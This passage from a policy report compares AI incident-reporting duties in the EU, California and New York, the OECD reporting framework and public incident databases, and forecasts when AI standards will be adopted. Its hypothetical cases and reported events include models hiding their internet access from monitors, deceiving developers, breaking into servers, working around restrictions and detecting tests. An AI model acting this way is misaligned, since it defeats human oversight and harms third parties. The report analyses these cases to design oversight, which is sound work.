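The reasoning is still worth keeping where it is available. If a model writes that it intends to hide a mistake, that is strong evidence, though the absence of such a statement proves little. A standard should therefore require logs to record reasoning in a separate field from tool calls and their results, and to note whether it is the full text or a summary. Investigators could then compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

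### Why the format may come first

A common log format lets engineers use the same monitoring tools with models from different suppliers, which is why OpenTelemetry's conventions developed without a law requiring them. Keeping logs longer and giving outsiders access to them raise companies' costs and legal risk, and mainly help regulators, injured people and their lawyers.

A format can also avoid some disagreements by making fields optional. A privacy group and a regulator may disagree about whether to keep prompts, but both can agree on which field a recorded prompt belongs in. Optional fields make records harder to compare, as they did in HL7's Version 2. US health care had settled the basic contents of an access log by 2004, but the argument over patients' access to that information has continued since 2009.

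The AI Act set a minimum retention period of six months for logs before any format for them existed. The minimum applies to whatever the system records, and for most systems the Act leaves the choice of events to the provider and the standards. A company can therefore obey the retention rule and still have nothing useful to show an investigator. HHS made a similar mistake in 2011, when it assumed that because hospitals had to keep logs, they had logs they could easily turn into reports.

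The format could still be late, particularly if new kinds of agents keep requiring new fields. The timing also depends partly on the policy choices. If regulators require companies to keep a record of exactly what a person saw before approving an action, standards bodies will have to define a field for it, and software companies will have to capture it.

European law already gives some outsiders access to logs or other evidence. The AI Act lets authorities that give reasons ask a provider for a high-risk system's logs. The EU's new product liability directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence to injured people who have a plausible claim, while protecting trade secrets. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Neither law gives people a general right to see the log of an AI decision about them, which would be the closest equivalent to the access report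 that HHS proposed.

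## Standards for reporting AI incidents

Investigators can use logs to explain an incident only if someone notices it and tells them. California has required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. The EU has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Legislators created these duties before anyone had agreed on what a report should contain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a detailed common format in 2025, but using it is voluntary, and its mandatory fields do not include the date of the incident or the name of the AI system.

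### Who has to report, and when

The table compares the main duties as they stood in late 2026. The state entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU entries come from the AI Act and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can choose to sign.

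| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a link to the state |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights duties | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California |
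| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | In practice, December 2027 for stand-alone systems | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

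Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so the agency that collects incident reports may hear about the worst cases later than the milder ones.

Under both state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

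These thresholds leave out some serious events. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is reportable in either state only if it leads to death or injury. A signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report the theft. SB 53 has two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one in its whistleblower provisions includes weight theft that damages property, but the one in its reporting provisions does not.

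California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but can fine only large developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's, but legislators secured the shorter deadline and a lower threshold of certainty, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York requires a developer to report once it has good reason to believe an incident has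 occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has.

Suppose that on 3 March 2027 engineers find signs in the logs that a model may have deceived its monitors, and a review confirms this on 20 March. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief, New York's report is due on 6 March. If California's 15 days run from the confirmation, its report is due on 4 April. New York could then receive its report four weeks before California does.

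### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute or court ruling had changed these state duties by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

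Congress can override state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states, for three years, from regulating the development of models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any rules more protective than the federal ones.

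That test would be hard to apply to incident reports. One state might require four facts within 72 hours, while a federal rule might require 20 facts within 15 days. The state's rule would be better for responding to an emergency, and the federal rule for finding patterns across cases.

California and New York have already provided for a federal system. Their agencies can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirements, and developers can then follow that instead. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California's law does not, so California could lose its own record of incidents if it accepted a federal system without asking for copies.

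### What a report contains

California and New York require the same four items in a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short description in plain language
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model

The two lists match because New York modelled its amended law on California's. Neither includes the model's version, the type of harm or a severity rating. The agencies could ask for more, and New York's agency has broad power to make rules. Signatories to the EU Code must give more detail, including which model was involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

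The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, tried to write a format that any country could use. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which tracks news reports), and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered essential.

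| Group | Number of fields | Mandatory fields | Examples of optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details | 9 | Title, description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material | Date, country, system name and version, developer |
| Harm | 4 | Severity, type of harm | Number of people affected |
| People and planet | 3 | None | Who was affected |
| Economic context | 4 | None | Industry, how widely the system was in use |
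| Data and input | 1 | None | Whether training data played a part |
| AI model | 3 | None | Whether several AI systems interacted |
| Task and output | 2 | None | How autonomous the system was |
| Other information | 3 | None | Steps to reproduce the incident |

The severity field has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident is one that has led to harm. This scale would let a regulator separate near misses from injuries without reading every description, as it would have to do with the four items in the state laws.

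The mandatory fields are an odd choice for a regulator, because a reporter could complete all seven without recording when the incident happened, which system was involved or who made it. The OECD probably chose them so that anyone could report, since a member of the public may not know a model's version. Developers do know it, and Perset and colleagues expect some users of the framework to make more fields mandatory. But if each country adds different fields, only the original seven will be certain to appear in every report.

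The OECD framework and the state laws also have little in common. A description of the incident is the only item that is clearly mandatory in both. The framework has no specific field for whether an incident happened during a developer's internal use of a model, and the smallest scale of use it lists is a pilot project.

### What the public databases count

Volunteers and researchers were collecting reports of AI incidents before governments required them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* compared two of the main collections in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Both have grown since, but newer totals would have the same problems.

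The AIID database covers alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The AIAAIC database also covers controversies, such as reports that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' images. Adding the two totals would count many events twice, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents.

Only six fields matched between AIID and AIAAIC: identification number, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). Each database assigns its own identification numbers, so the numbers themselves do not match. AIAAIC also recorded the country and industry, which were missing from AIID's basic records, while AIID recorded who was allegedly harmed, which AIAAIC did not record in the same way. AIID's reviewers also classify incidents under separate schemes, one of which has 70 criteria. These give researchers more detail, but they cannot match it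 to AIAAIC's records.

The totals also depend on who has time to contribute. Four named people had submitted about half of AIID's incidents, and its most common sources were American and British news outlets. If one of those four people stopped submitting, the count could fall without AI becoming any safer. News reports are a poor source for events inside laboratories, because journalists usually learn only what a company or a leaker tells them.

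The OECD planned to open its own monitor to public submissions, according to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on its website. This would test the framework on real reports but would not make the reports representative, because people would still choose whether to submit them.

### One event under four sets of rules

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it should not have had. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table below classifies four hypothetical versions of such an event. In each, a developer is using a frontier model in its own laboratory, outside any test designed to provoke the behaviour.

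| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | OECD severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty setting lets the model read public web pages | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| The model hides its internet access from the monitoring system | Probably not reportable | Reportable if this materially increased catastrophic risk | Hazard or serious hazard |
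| The model breaks into another company's server and copies files | Reportable within 5 days | Not reportable, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk or caused catastrophic harm | Incident |
| The break-in disables a hospital system and a patient dies | Reportable within 10 days, or sooner because of the break-in | Reportable within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Serious incident |

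The state and EU rules treat the death the same way but treat the two middle cases in opposite ways. The states may require a report when a model hides something from its developer, even if it does nothing else, but not when it openly breaks into another company. The EU Code requires a report of the break-in but probably not of the concealment. The break-in resembles the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported in the EU but which California's officials considered below their reporting threshold.

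Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply to any of these versions, because a research model in a laboratory is not a high-risk system on the market. The EU Code's entries are also less certain than they look, because the AI Act excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exempts an unreleased model. Lawyers can also reach the opposite conclusion, as Herbosch did in arguing that the Hugging Face breach was reportable.

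The second version requires judging whether the model deceived its developer and whether the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes both judgements first, using its own logs, and has an interest in answering no.

The state duties also depend on the size of the model. If the research model had used less than 10^26 operations, California would encourage the developer to report but not require it, even after the death. An earlier New York State Senate bill used a wider definition, which covered a frontier model acting on its own rather than at a user's request if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The third version would probably have qualified under it.

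### Near misses and internal use

A model that tries and fails to reach the internet has caused no harm, but the attempt may reveal the same fault as a successful one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how to handle near misses, including voluntary channels alongside mandatory reports above a threshold. This division makes sense for AI because a developer could not write a full report on every blocked attempt.

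But voluntary channels may receive few reports. The US Common Formats for medical errors included near misses, but most eligible safety organisations sent nothing to the first national dashboards. Regulators could instead require developers to submit regular totals for a few kinds of near miss. Regulators would have to decide whether repeated attempts count as one event or many, as with the 20 visa applications.

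California and New York require large developers to send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the agency must agree to the change.

A regulator could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident happens. It would still need incident reports, because a developer can assess a risk as low while its engineers repeatedly find models working around restrictions. A list of those cases would let the regulator check the assessment against what had happened.

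### Confidential filings and duplicate reports

Nobody outside the governments concerned can tell how well the reporting duties are working. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports, but it gives no count of filings. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. The notification of the Hugging Face breach in the EU became known through later disclosures, so it is little evidence of how many other reports the authorities have received.

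Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. This may make developers more willing to describe security weaknesses, which criminals could exploit if the reports were public. The annual summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and the agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a breakdown by type of incident might identify a company, and the first Californian summary could therefore contain little more than a count of incidents.

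That number would be hard to interpret even if every developer reported honestly, because these formats, like drug reaction reports, do not record total use. A developer with one incident in ten million hours of agent work has 50 times the incident rate of a developer with two incidents in a billion hours.

An agency that asked for usage figures would have to choose a unit. Hours of work suit agents, while the number of conversations may suit a chatbot. Neither works well for incidents during training. A developer could report two or three totals each quarter, without attaching them to particular incidents or revealing what its customers did.

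Overlapping reporting duties also make incidents hard to count. One event may require reports to California, New York and the EU, as well as to the regulators responsible for hospitals, banks or data protection. Both states' requirements apply in addition to those of other laws. Without a shared case number, an analyst who pools the reports has to guess from the descriptions which ones concern the same event. The E2B format for reporting drug reactions solved this with a worldwide case number, and AI regulators could add one without agreeing on any other definition.

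The EU has reduced some of the duplication. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. This saves companies work, but a regulator counting AI incidents also has to search the medical device reports and work out which involved AI.

### Milestones for incident reports

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions lacked legal mandates, common taxonomies and systematic procedures for reporting incidents. A few jurisdictions have since passed laws, but the other four layers remain underdeveloped.

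| Milestone | OECD framework | Items in the California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | January 2023, expert group set up | September 2025, SB 53 signed |
| First usable draft | Early 2025 | 2026, through California's portal |
| Stable version | No clear date | No clear date |
| Legal requirement | None | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in New York |
| Majority use | No evidence that it was reached | Unknown, because filings are confidential |
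| Comparable use | Not reached | Not reached |

The state column looks more advanced because the law came first and its four items were easy to write. The OECD's experts took about two years to produce a longer list, which no regulator in the table above has adopted. The definition of a frontier developer is also unsettled. The California Department of Technology invites comments on it on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and must recommend any changes every year from January 2027.

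### Whether to start with rough forms

Regulators that start with rough forms learn about serious incidents sooner and can investigate them individually. The first reports also show which fields people misunderstand or leave blank, much as connectathons did for FHIR. A committee that tried to define every kind of AI incident in advance would probably have missed some that occurred in 2026.

The argument against adopting reporting forms early is that they are hard to replace. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning national systems after they are in use would be "costly and inefficient". Drug companies' investment in the second version of E2B probably slowed the move to the third. Among American states, New York has already adopted California's definition along with its gaps, including the exclusion of thefts of model weights in which nobody is injured. The FRONTIER Act could make such gaps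 harder to close by barring new state reporting duties.

I think the case for starting now is stronger, mainly because there are so few frontier developers. Changing a form that a handful of companies send to a few agencies costs far less than rebuilding the databases of the pharmaceutical industry. That advantage will shrink if legislators extend the reporting duty to the thousands of businesses that use AI. Regulators could also use language models to sort old descriptions into new fields, and have people check the results.

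Even a rough reporting form should include the date, the exact version of the model, a case number that every agency uses, and a separate entry for each harm, because better software cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. California and New York currently require only one of these details, the date. Developers should also have to keep the relevant logs until the regulator closes the case.

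## A forecast from the case histories

Where a law eventually required a health standard, the legal deadline came about 8 to 32 years after work on the standard began. Three of the eight health cases never led to a general requirement. Adjusted for the differences between health care and AI, this record suggests that a law will first require a detailed format for AI incident reports in about 2032, and formats for logs and evaluations a few years later. Regulators will probably not be able to compare records across companies until the late 2030s or the 2040s. These dates are this report's estimates, and each could be wrong by many years.

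### Years between milestones

The table shows how many years each case took to reach each milestone, counted from its starting point. It leaves out NIST's draft guidance and the researchers' formats for test results because they have no clear starting date.

| Case | Start | Usable draft | Stable version | Legal requirement | Majority use | Comparable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 Version 2 | March 1987 | 1.5 | About 5 | None | 22 at most | Not after 39 |
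| HL7 Version 3 | April 1996 | About 5 | About 7 | Particular uses only | Not in the US | No evidence |
| FHIR | August 2011 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 11.4 | About 10 (71% after 13) | Not after 15 |
| Claims attachments | August 1996 | 9.1 | 17 to 20 | 31.8 | About 34 (expected) | Not after 30 |
| First E2B format | July 1997 | 0 | 3.6 | 8.3 in Europe | About 8 in Europe | Partly |
| E2B(R3) | 2004 | About 5 | 7 to 9 | About 18 in Europe, 22 in the US | About 18 in Europe | Partly |
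| Common Formats | 2005 | About 3 | No clear date | None | No evidence | Not after 21 |
| Health access logs | August 1996 | About 5 | About 8 | About 18, for standard contents | 17 at most | Not after 30 |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | May 2023 | 2.4 | 3.2 | None | No figures | Not reached |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (logging) | March 2024 | 1.7 | 3.2 (planned) | None | Not reached | Not reached |
| prEN 18229-1 (logging) | May 2023 | 3.0 | 4.0 (planned) | None | Not reached | Not reached |
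| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | 2024 | Under 1 | No date | None | No figures | Not reached |
| International network's test guidance | November 2024 | 1.7 | Not reached | None | No figures | Not reached |
| OECD incident framework | January 2023 | 2.1 | No date | None | No evidence | Not reached |
| California's incident items | September 2025 | Under 1 | No date | 0.3 | Unknown | Not reached |

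The AI standards seem to be moving faster than the health standards did, but most have only reached the stages that health standards also reached quickly. HL7 had a usable draft of Version 2 after 18 months, and 39 years later hospitals still cannot pool Version 2 records without repairing them first. A quick first draft is therefore weak evidence that later milestones will come quickly.

The intervals also depend on where the count starts. FHIR took 11.4 years to become a legal requirement counting from Grieve's first draft, but almost 27 counting from 1996, when HL7 began the modelling that FHIR reused. The count for the first E2B format starts when ICH endorsed a finished guideline, so the figures leave out the time ICH spent writing the guideline.

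### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting estimates how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. Listing the steps and adding up the time for each tends to give too short a total, because it leaves out delays nobody has thought of. The EU's AI standards show why it helps to start from past projects, because the Commission's deadline gave the standards bodies much less time than they normally took.

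The OECD's incident framework, published in February 2025, can serve as a worked example. The forecast uses FHIR as the reference case to estimate when a law might require companies to use one format of this kind. The estimate depends on which stage of FHIR's development the framework's current stage is comparable to.

FHIR's first draft appeared in August 2011, 11 years and 4 to 5 months before the US deadline of 31 December 2022. If the framework is like that draft, adding the same interval to February 2025 gives a forecast of mid-2036. If the framework is more like FHIR's first trial version of February 2014, the interval is 8 years and 11 months, and the forecast is around January 2034.

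The OECD's framework falls somewhere between the two. Experts spent about two years on it, far longer than Grieve spent on FHIR's first draft. But FHIR had been tested between independent systems by the time of its first trial version, whereas no regulator has yet tried the OECD's format on real reports.

The forecast depends more on the choice of reference case than on the choice of stage. The next table treats the OECD framework as a usable draft and applies the interval from each health standard that became a legal requirement. The dates are this report's calculations.

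| Reference case | Years from usable draft to legal requirement | Implied date for the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| First E2B format, Europe | 8.3 | Mid-2033 |
| FHIR | 8.9 | January 2034 |
| E2B(R3), Europe | 13.0 | Early 2038 |
| Health access logs | About 13 | About 2038 |
| Claims attachments | 22.7 | Late 2047 |

E2B is the closest match in subject, because it is also a format for reporting harm to a regulator, and companies already had to report harm before they had to use it. FHIR is the best-documented case. The forecasts based on the two are almost the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but two cases could easily agree by chance.

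### Selection bias

The forecast includes Version 3 and claims attachments because using only FHIR and E2B would leave out the standards that went badly. HL7 finished Version 3 in a reasonable time, but few organisations outside national programmes adopted its messages. The attachment standard will become compulsory 32 years after Congress asked for it.

For the five health standards in the table above, the median wait from usable draft to legal requirement is about 13 years. That figure excludes Version 2, Version 3 and the Common Formats, which have not become compulsory and so have no completed wait to measure. If all three are counted as waits that have not yet ended, the median of the eight is between 13 and 23 years. Version 2 arguably should not count, since hospitals adopted it without a law, and without it the median is again about 13.

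The sample could also make the forecast too pessimistic. Health care is well known for slow standards, and the claims attachment standard is in the sample partly because its delay was so long. A sample that included shipping containers or the web might give shorter intervals. But the forecast could also be too optimistic, because standards that failed early tend to leave few records. MEDIX, the rival to Version 2, never published a standard, so it has no milestones to put in the table.

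The eight cases are also not independent. HL7 reused Version 3 in FHIR, in E2B(R3) and in the documents for claims attachments, so one organisation's design problems affected several cases. HHS or its agencies oversaw most of the US cases. The sample therefore contains less information than eight independent cases would, and the forecast ranges for AI should be wide.

### Testing a past forecast

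US doctors' adoption of electronic health records is a useful test because researchers published forecasts early and the government measured what happened. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of nationwide electronic records within ten years. In *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006) asked whether practices of ten or fewer doctors would meet that goal.

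They used the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass developed to predict sales of new products. In a simple yearly form, it is:

```
new adopters this year = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A)
```

M is the number of practices that will eventually adopt, and A is the number that already have. The coefficient p is the chance that a practice adopts because of outside influences, such as advertising or regulation. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows as more practices adopt.

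Suppose 1,000 practices will eventually buy a system, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.3. In the first year, nobody has a neighbour to copy, so only 10 practices adopt. Once 500 have adopted, another (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5) × 500, or 80, adopt per year. At 900, imitation is stronger but only 100 practices remain, so 28 adopt per year. The total follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 11 years in this example.

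Ford and colleagues had survey figures for only three years, 2001 to 2003. For 2003 they averaged four surveys and found that about 18% of doctors in small practices used electronic records. They searched for values of p and q that kept the curve within half a percentage point of all three figures. They also fitted the curve to figures one standard deviation higher and one standard deviation lower, to get an optimistic and a conservative version.

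All three curves levelled off around 2024, at 95%, 90% and 87%. The researchers concluded that small practices would miss the 2014 goal by about a decade. As a check, they ran the model back to 1991 and got adoption below 1%, in line with a report from that year. But they estimated two coefficients from only three data points, so quite different curves would have fitted almost as well. They also warned that adoption might come in sudden leaps rather than along a smooth curve.

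#### What happened to adoption

ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) gives the share of all office-based doctors with electronic records under three definitions. "Any" includes partly electronic systems, "basic" requires a set of core functions such as ordering prescriptions and viewing test results, and "certified" covers products that have passed the federal certification programme.

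| Year | Any system | Basic system | Certified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 21% | No figure | No figure |
| 2008 | 42% | 17% | No figure |
| 2010 | 51% | 28% | No figure |
| 2012 | 72% | 40% | No figure |
| 2014 | 83% | 51% | 74% |
| 2018 | 90% | No figure | 82% |
| 2024 | 95% | No figure | 91% |

The final level of adoption was close to the 2006 forecast, although the forecast covered only small practices, which lag behind larger ones. But adoption reached that level sooner than the curve implied and had nearly levelled off by 2018.

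Blavin and Buntin (2013), in *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records*, report that Ford and other colleagues updated the model in 2009 with 13 studies and predicted 47% adoption in small practices by 2014. According to Heisey-Grove and Patel (2015), in *Any, Certified, and Basic*, 64% of doctors working alone had some electronic system that year, as did 97% of those in practices of 11 or more. But fewer than a third of the doctors working alone used all the basic functions. For these doctors, the forecast was well below actual adoption if any electronic system counts, but too high if adoption means using all the basic functions.

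#### The effect of the 2009 subsidies

The HITECH Act of February 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments, starting in 2011, for using certified records. A curve fitted to data from 2001 to 2003 could not account for this subsidy. The share of doctors with any system rose by 21 percentage points between 2010 and 2012, the fastest two-year gain in ONC's figures. However, adoption had already doubled between 2004 and 2008, and a Bass curve is steepest in the middle even without a subsidy, so HITECH may not have caused all of the increase.

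Studies of hospitals support an effect on adoption but disagree about its size. One compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones. Gregory's *HITECH ACT boosted EHR adoption in hospitals* reports that the annual increase in adoption among eligible hospitals grew from 3.2% before the law to 14.2% by 2015. The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* adds that the increases at ineligible hospitals were much smaller, and attributes the gains to the Act.

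*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* found a smaller effect. Adoption at independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, but the study estimates that it would have reached 67% without the Act. At that slower rate, these hospitals would have needed roughly another year and a half to reach 77%. That is a modest gain for a programme that offered hospitals up to $27 billion, although the study covers only the programme's early years.

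The effect on doctors is less clear. A study led by Stephen Mennemeyer found that the payments had a weak effect and that "imitation" drove most adoption (reported in Medical Xpress, 2015). But Mennemeyer's explanation of imitation includes doctors responding to mandates as well as copying their peers, so the result doesn't necessarily show that government policy had little influence.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, predicted that 85% of doctors would adopt electronic health records by 2014 with HITECH and 40% without it. Neither definition of adoption makes both predictions look right. If any system counts, ONC's figure for 2014 was 83%, close to the predicted 85%, but adoption had already passed 40% in 2008, before the law existed. On the basic definition, the 40% is more plausible, but only 51% of doctors had adopted by 2014, far below 85%.

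Experts did better on the stricter definition. In November 2010, Blavin and Buntin gathered 18 experts, who gave anonymous estimates, discussed the results and estimated again. After the discussion, their average projections for the use of records under the subsidy rules fell, and the spread nearly always narrowed. For 2014, they expected 73% of primary care doctors in large practices and 50% of those in small ones to have at least a basic system. Weighting the groups by size, and allowing for uncertainty about doctors in other specialties, gives an overall projection of 44% to 56%. The actual figure was 51%. The panel had an easier task than Ford and colleagues, because it met much later and knew about the subsidies.

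#### Lessons for an AI forecast

An AI forecast needs to define adoption, because the figures for "any" and "basic" adoption differed by 32 points in 2014. It also has to be conditional on policy, because a subsidy or mandate can move a date by a year or more and the Bass model can't predict one. *Evaluating the Applications of Health Information Technologies in China* lists a constant potential market among the model's other assumptions. But the number of organisations that need an AI reporting format could jump suddenly if legislators extended the reporting duty from developers to the businesses that use AI.

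There is too little adoption data on the AI standards to fit a Bass curve. No survey gives even one year's figure for the share of developers who use the OECD's fields, let alone three years' figures. Comparing intervals from past cases is cruder but does not require such data.

Finally, a forecast of when most organizations will use a standard is a poor guide to when they will use it in comparable ways. Barker, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, measured whether doctors could find, send, receive and integrate patient records electronically. By 2021 only 16% of office-based doctors did all four, eleven years after half of them had some kind of electronic system.

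### Reasons AI standards could be faster

The strongest reason to expect shorter intervals is that there are few leading AI developers. They can test a draft form together in a week, and regulators can talk to all of them. The legal requirement to use FHIR also worked through a limited number of software companies. This advantage applies less to logging than to evaluation and incident reporting, because thousands of businesses run AI agents and each has its own software.

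The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, shows how quickly AI companies can adopt a format. Anthropic released it in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. Version 2 of HL7's standard took longer than that to go from its founding meeting to a proof of concept.

MCP spread quickly because an agent that supports it can immediately use tools that other people have built. A common log format has some of the same appeal, but a common incident report does not. MCP also became popular before it was stable. Its March 2025 revision added support for batched requests, which the June revision removed. MCP is therefore good evidence that logging formats could reach majority use quickly, but not that they would have a stable version early or that incident reporting would spread as fast.

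AI could also help people write and use standards. Vreeman (2026) reports in *Embracing AI as a Force Multiplier for Health Data Standards* that HL7 now publishes its specifications, including drafts open for comment, in a form that language models can read easily. Developers can ask an AI assistant to write FHIR code or explain a rule. Vreeman is promoting HL7's own policy and gives no measurements, but these tools plausibly reduce the work of adopting a standard.

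AI seems less likely to shorten the whole process by much. If it halved the drafting time in an ordinary ISO project, the project could still take more than two years under ISO's limits, because members need time to comment and vote. That would save a little over a year, compared with the eight years or more between usable draft and legal requirement in the health cases. Most of that wait came after drafting, while regulators chose a standard and organisations prepared for it.

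A serious accident could lead legislators to create a legal duty sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up the work that follows, which is defining the fields and persuading organisations to fill them in. After *To Err Is Human* drew attention to medical errors, Congress took about six years to act, and national statistics took another 14 years.

### Reasons they could be slower

The main reason to expect evaluation standards to take longer than those for logging and incident reporting is that some of the science is unsettled. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for international technical protocols for AI, but acknowledge that methods for assessing behaviour such as the drift of AI agents are "fragmented and underdeveloped". When HL7 standardised the message for a blood test, the test itself was already well understood. AI evaluators still disagree about what some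 of their tests measure, and models can increasingly detect those tests.

Secrecy makes mistakes slower to find, because AI developers are unlikely to compare their records as openly as programmers compared their systems at FHIR's connectathons. If two developers interpret a field differently, the agency that receives both reports may be the only one able to notice.

Rivalry between states could also get in the way. Wasi and colleagues describe governments using export controls and industrial policy to gain an advantage in AI, which makes a treaty unlikely. They argue that technical formats can spread anyway, because a company saves money by preparing one set of documents for several markets. This argument is convincing for routine documents but less so for reports of dangerous failures, which may reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. Governments could adopt identical forms and still refuse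 to share what companies write in them.

AI systems also change faster than health records did. If standards bodies repeatedly revise the core of a standard to keep up, companies have a good reason to wait to adopt it, as US health care providers and insurers did with attachments.

The reasons to expect faster progress in AI apply mostly to the early milestones, while secrecy, rivalry and unsettled measurements mostly slow comparable use. The estimates below therefore shorten the early intervals where there are few users, but do not assume that AI will reach comparable use faster than health care did.

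### Estimates for AI standards

All the future dates in the next two tables are this report's estimates. They are judgements informed by the case histories, because the sample is too small for a statistical model. Each cell gives a central estimate, then a range in brackets that is meant to leave about a one-in-ten chance each of an earlier and a later date.

| Milestone | Evaluation | Logging | Incident reporting |
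|---|---|---|---|
| Usable draft | Reached in 2026, for automated tests | Reached by 2025 | Reached in 2025 |
| Stable version | 2030 (2028 to 2036) | 2028 (2027 to 2032) | 2029 (2027 to 2035) |
| Legal requirement | 2035 (2030 to 2046) | 2033 (2029 to 2044) | 2032 (2028 to 2042) |
| Majority use | 2032 (2029 to 2041) | 2030 (2027 to 2037) | 2032 (2028 to 2042) |
| Comparable use | 2040 (2033 to after 2050) | 2042 (2034 to after 2050) | 2037 (2031 to after 2050) |

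The evaluation column covers test procedures and formats for results, but not the scores at which a model would be too dangerous to release. A legal requirement means that at least one large jurisdiction, such as the EU or California, makes developers use a detailed published format. California's four items are too few to count. The dates for legal requirements assume that such a requirement is eventually adopted, as happened in only five of the eight health cases. Majority use means use by most of the leading developers or, for logging, by most companies that run AI agents.

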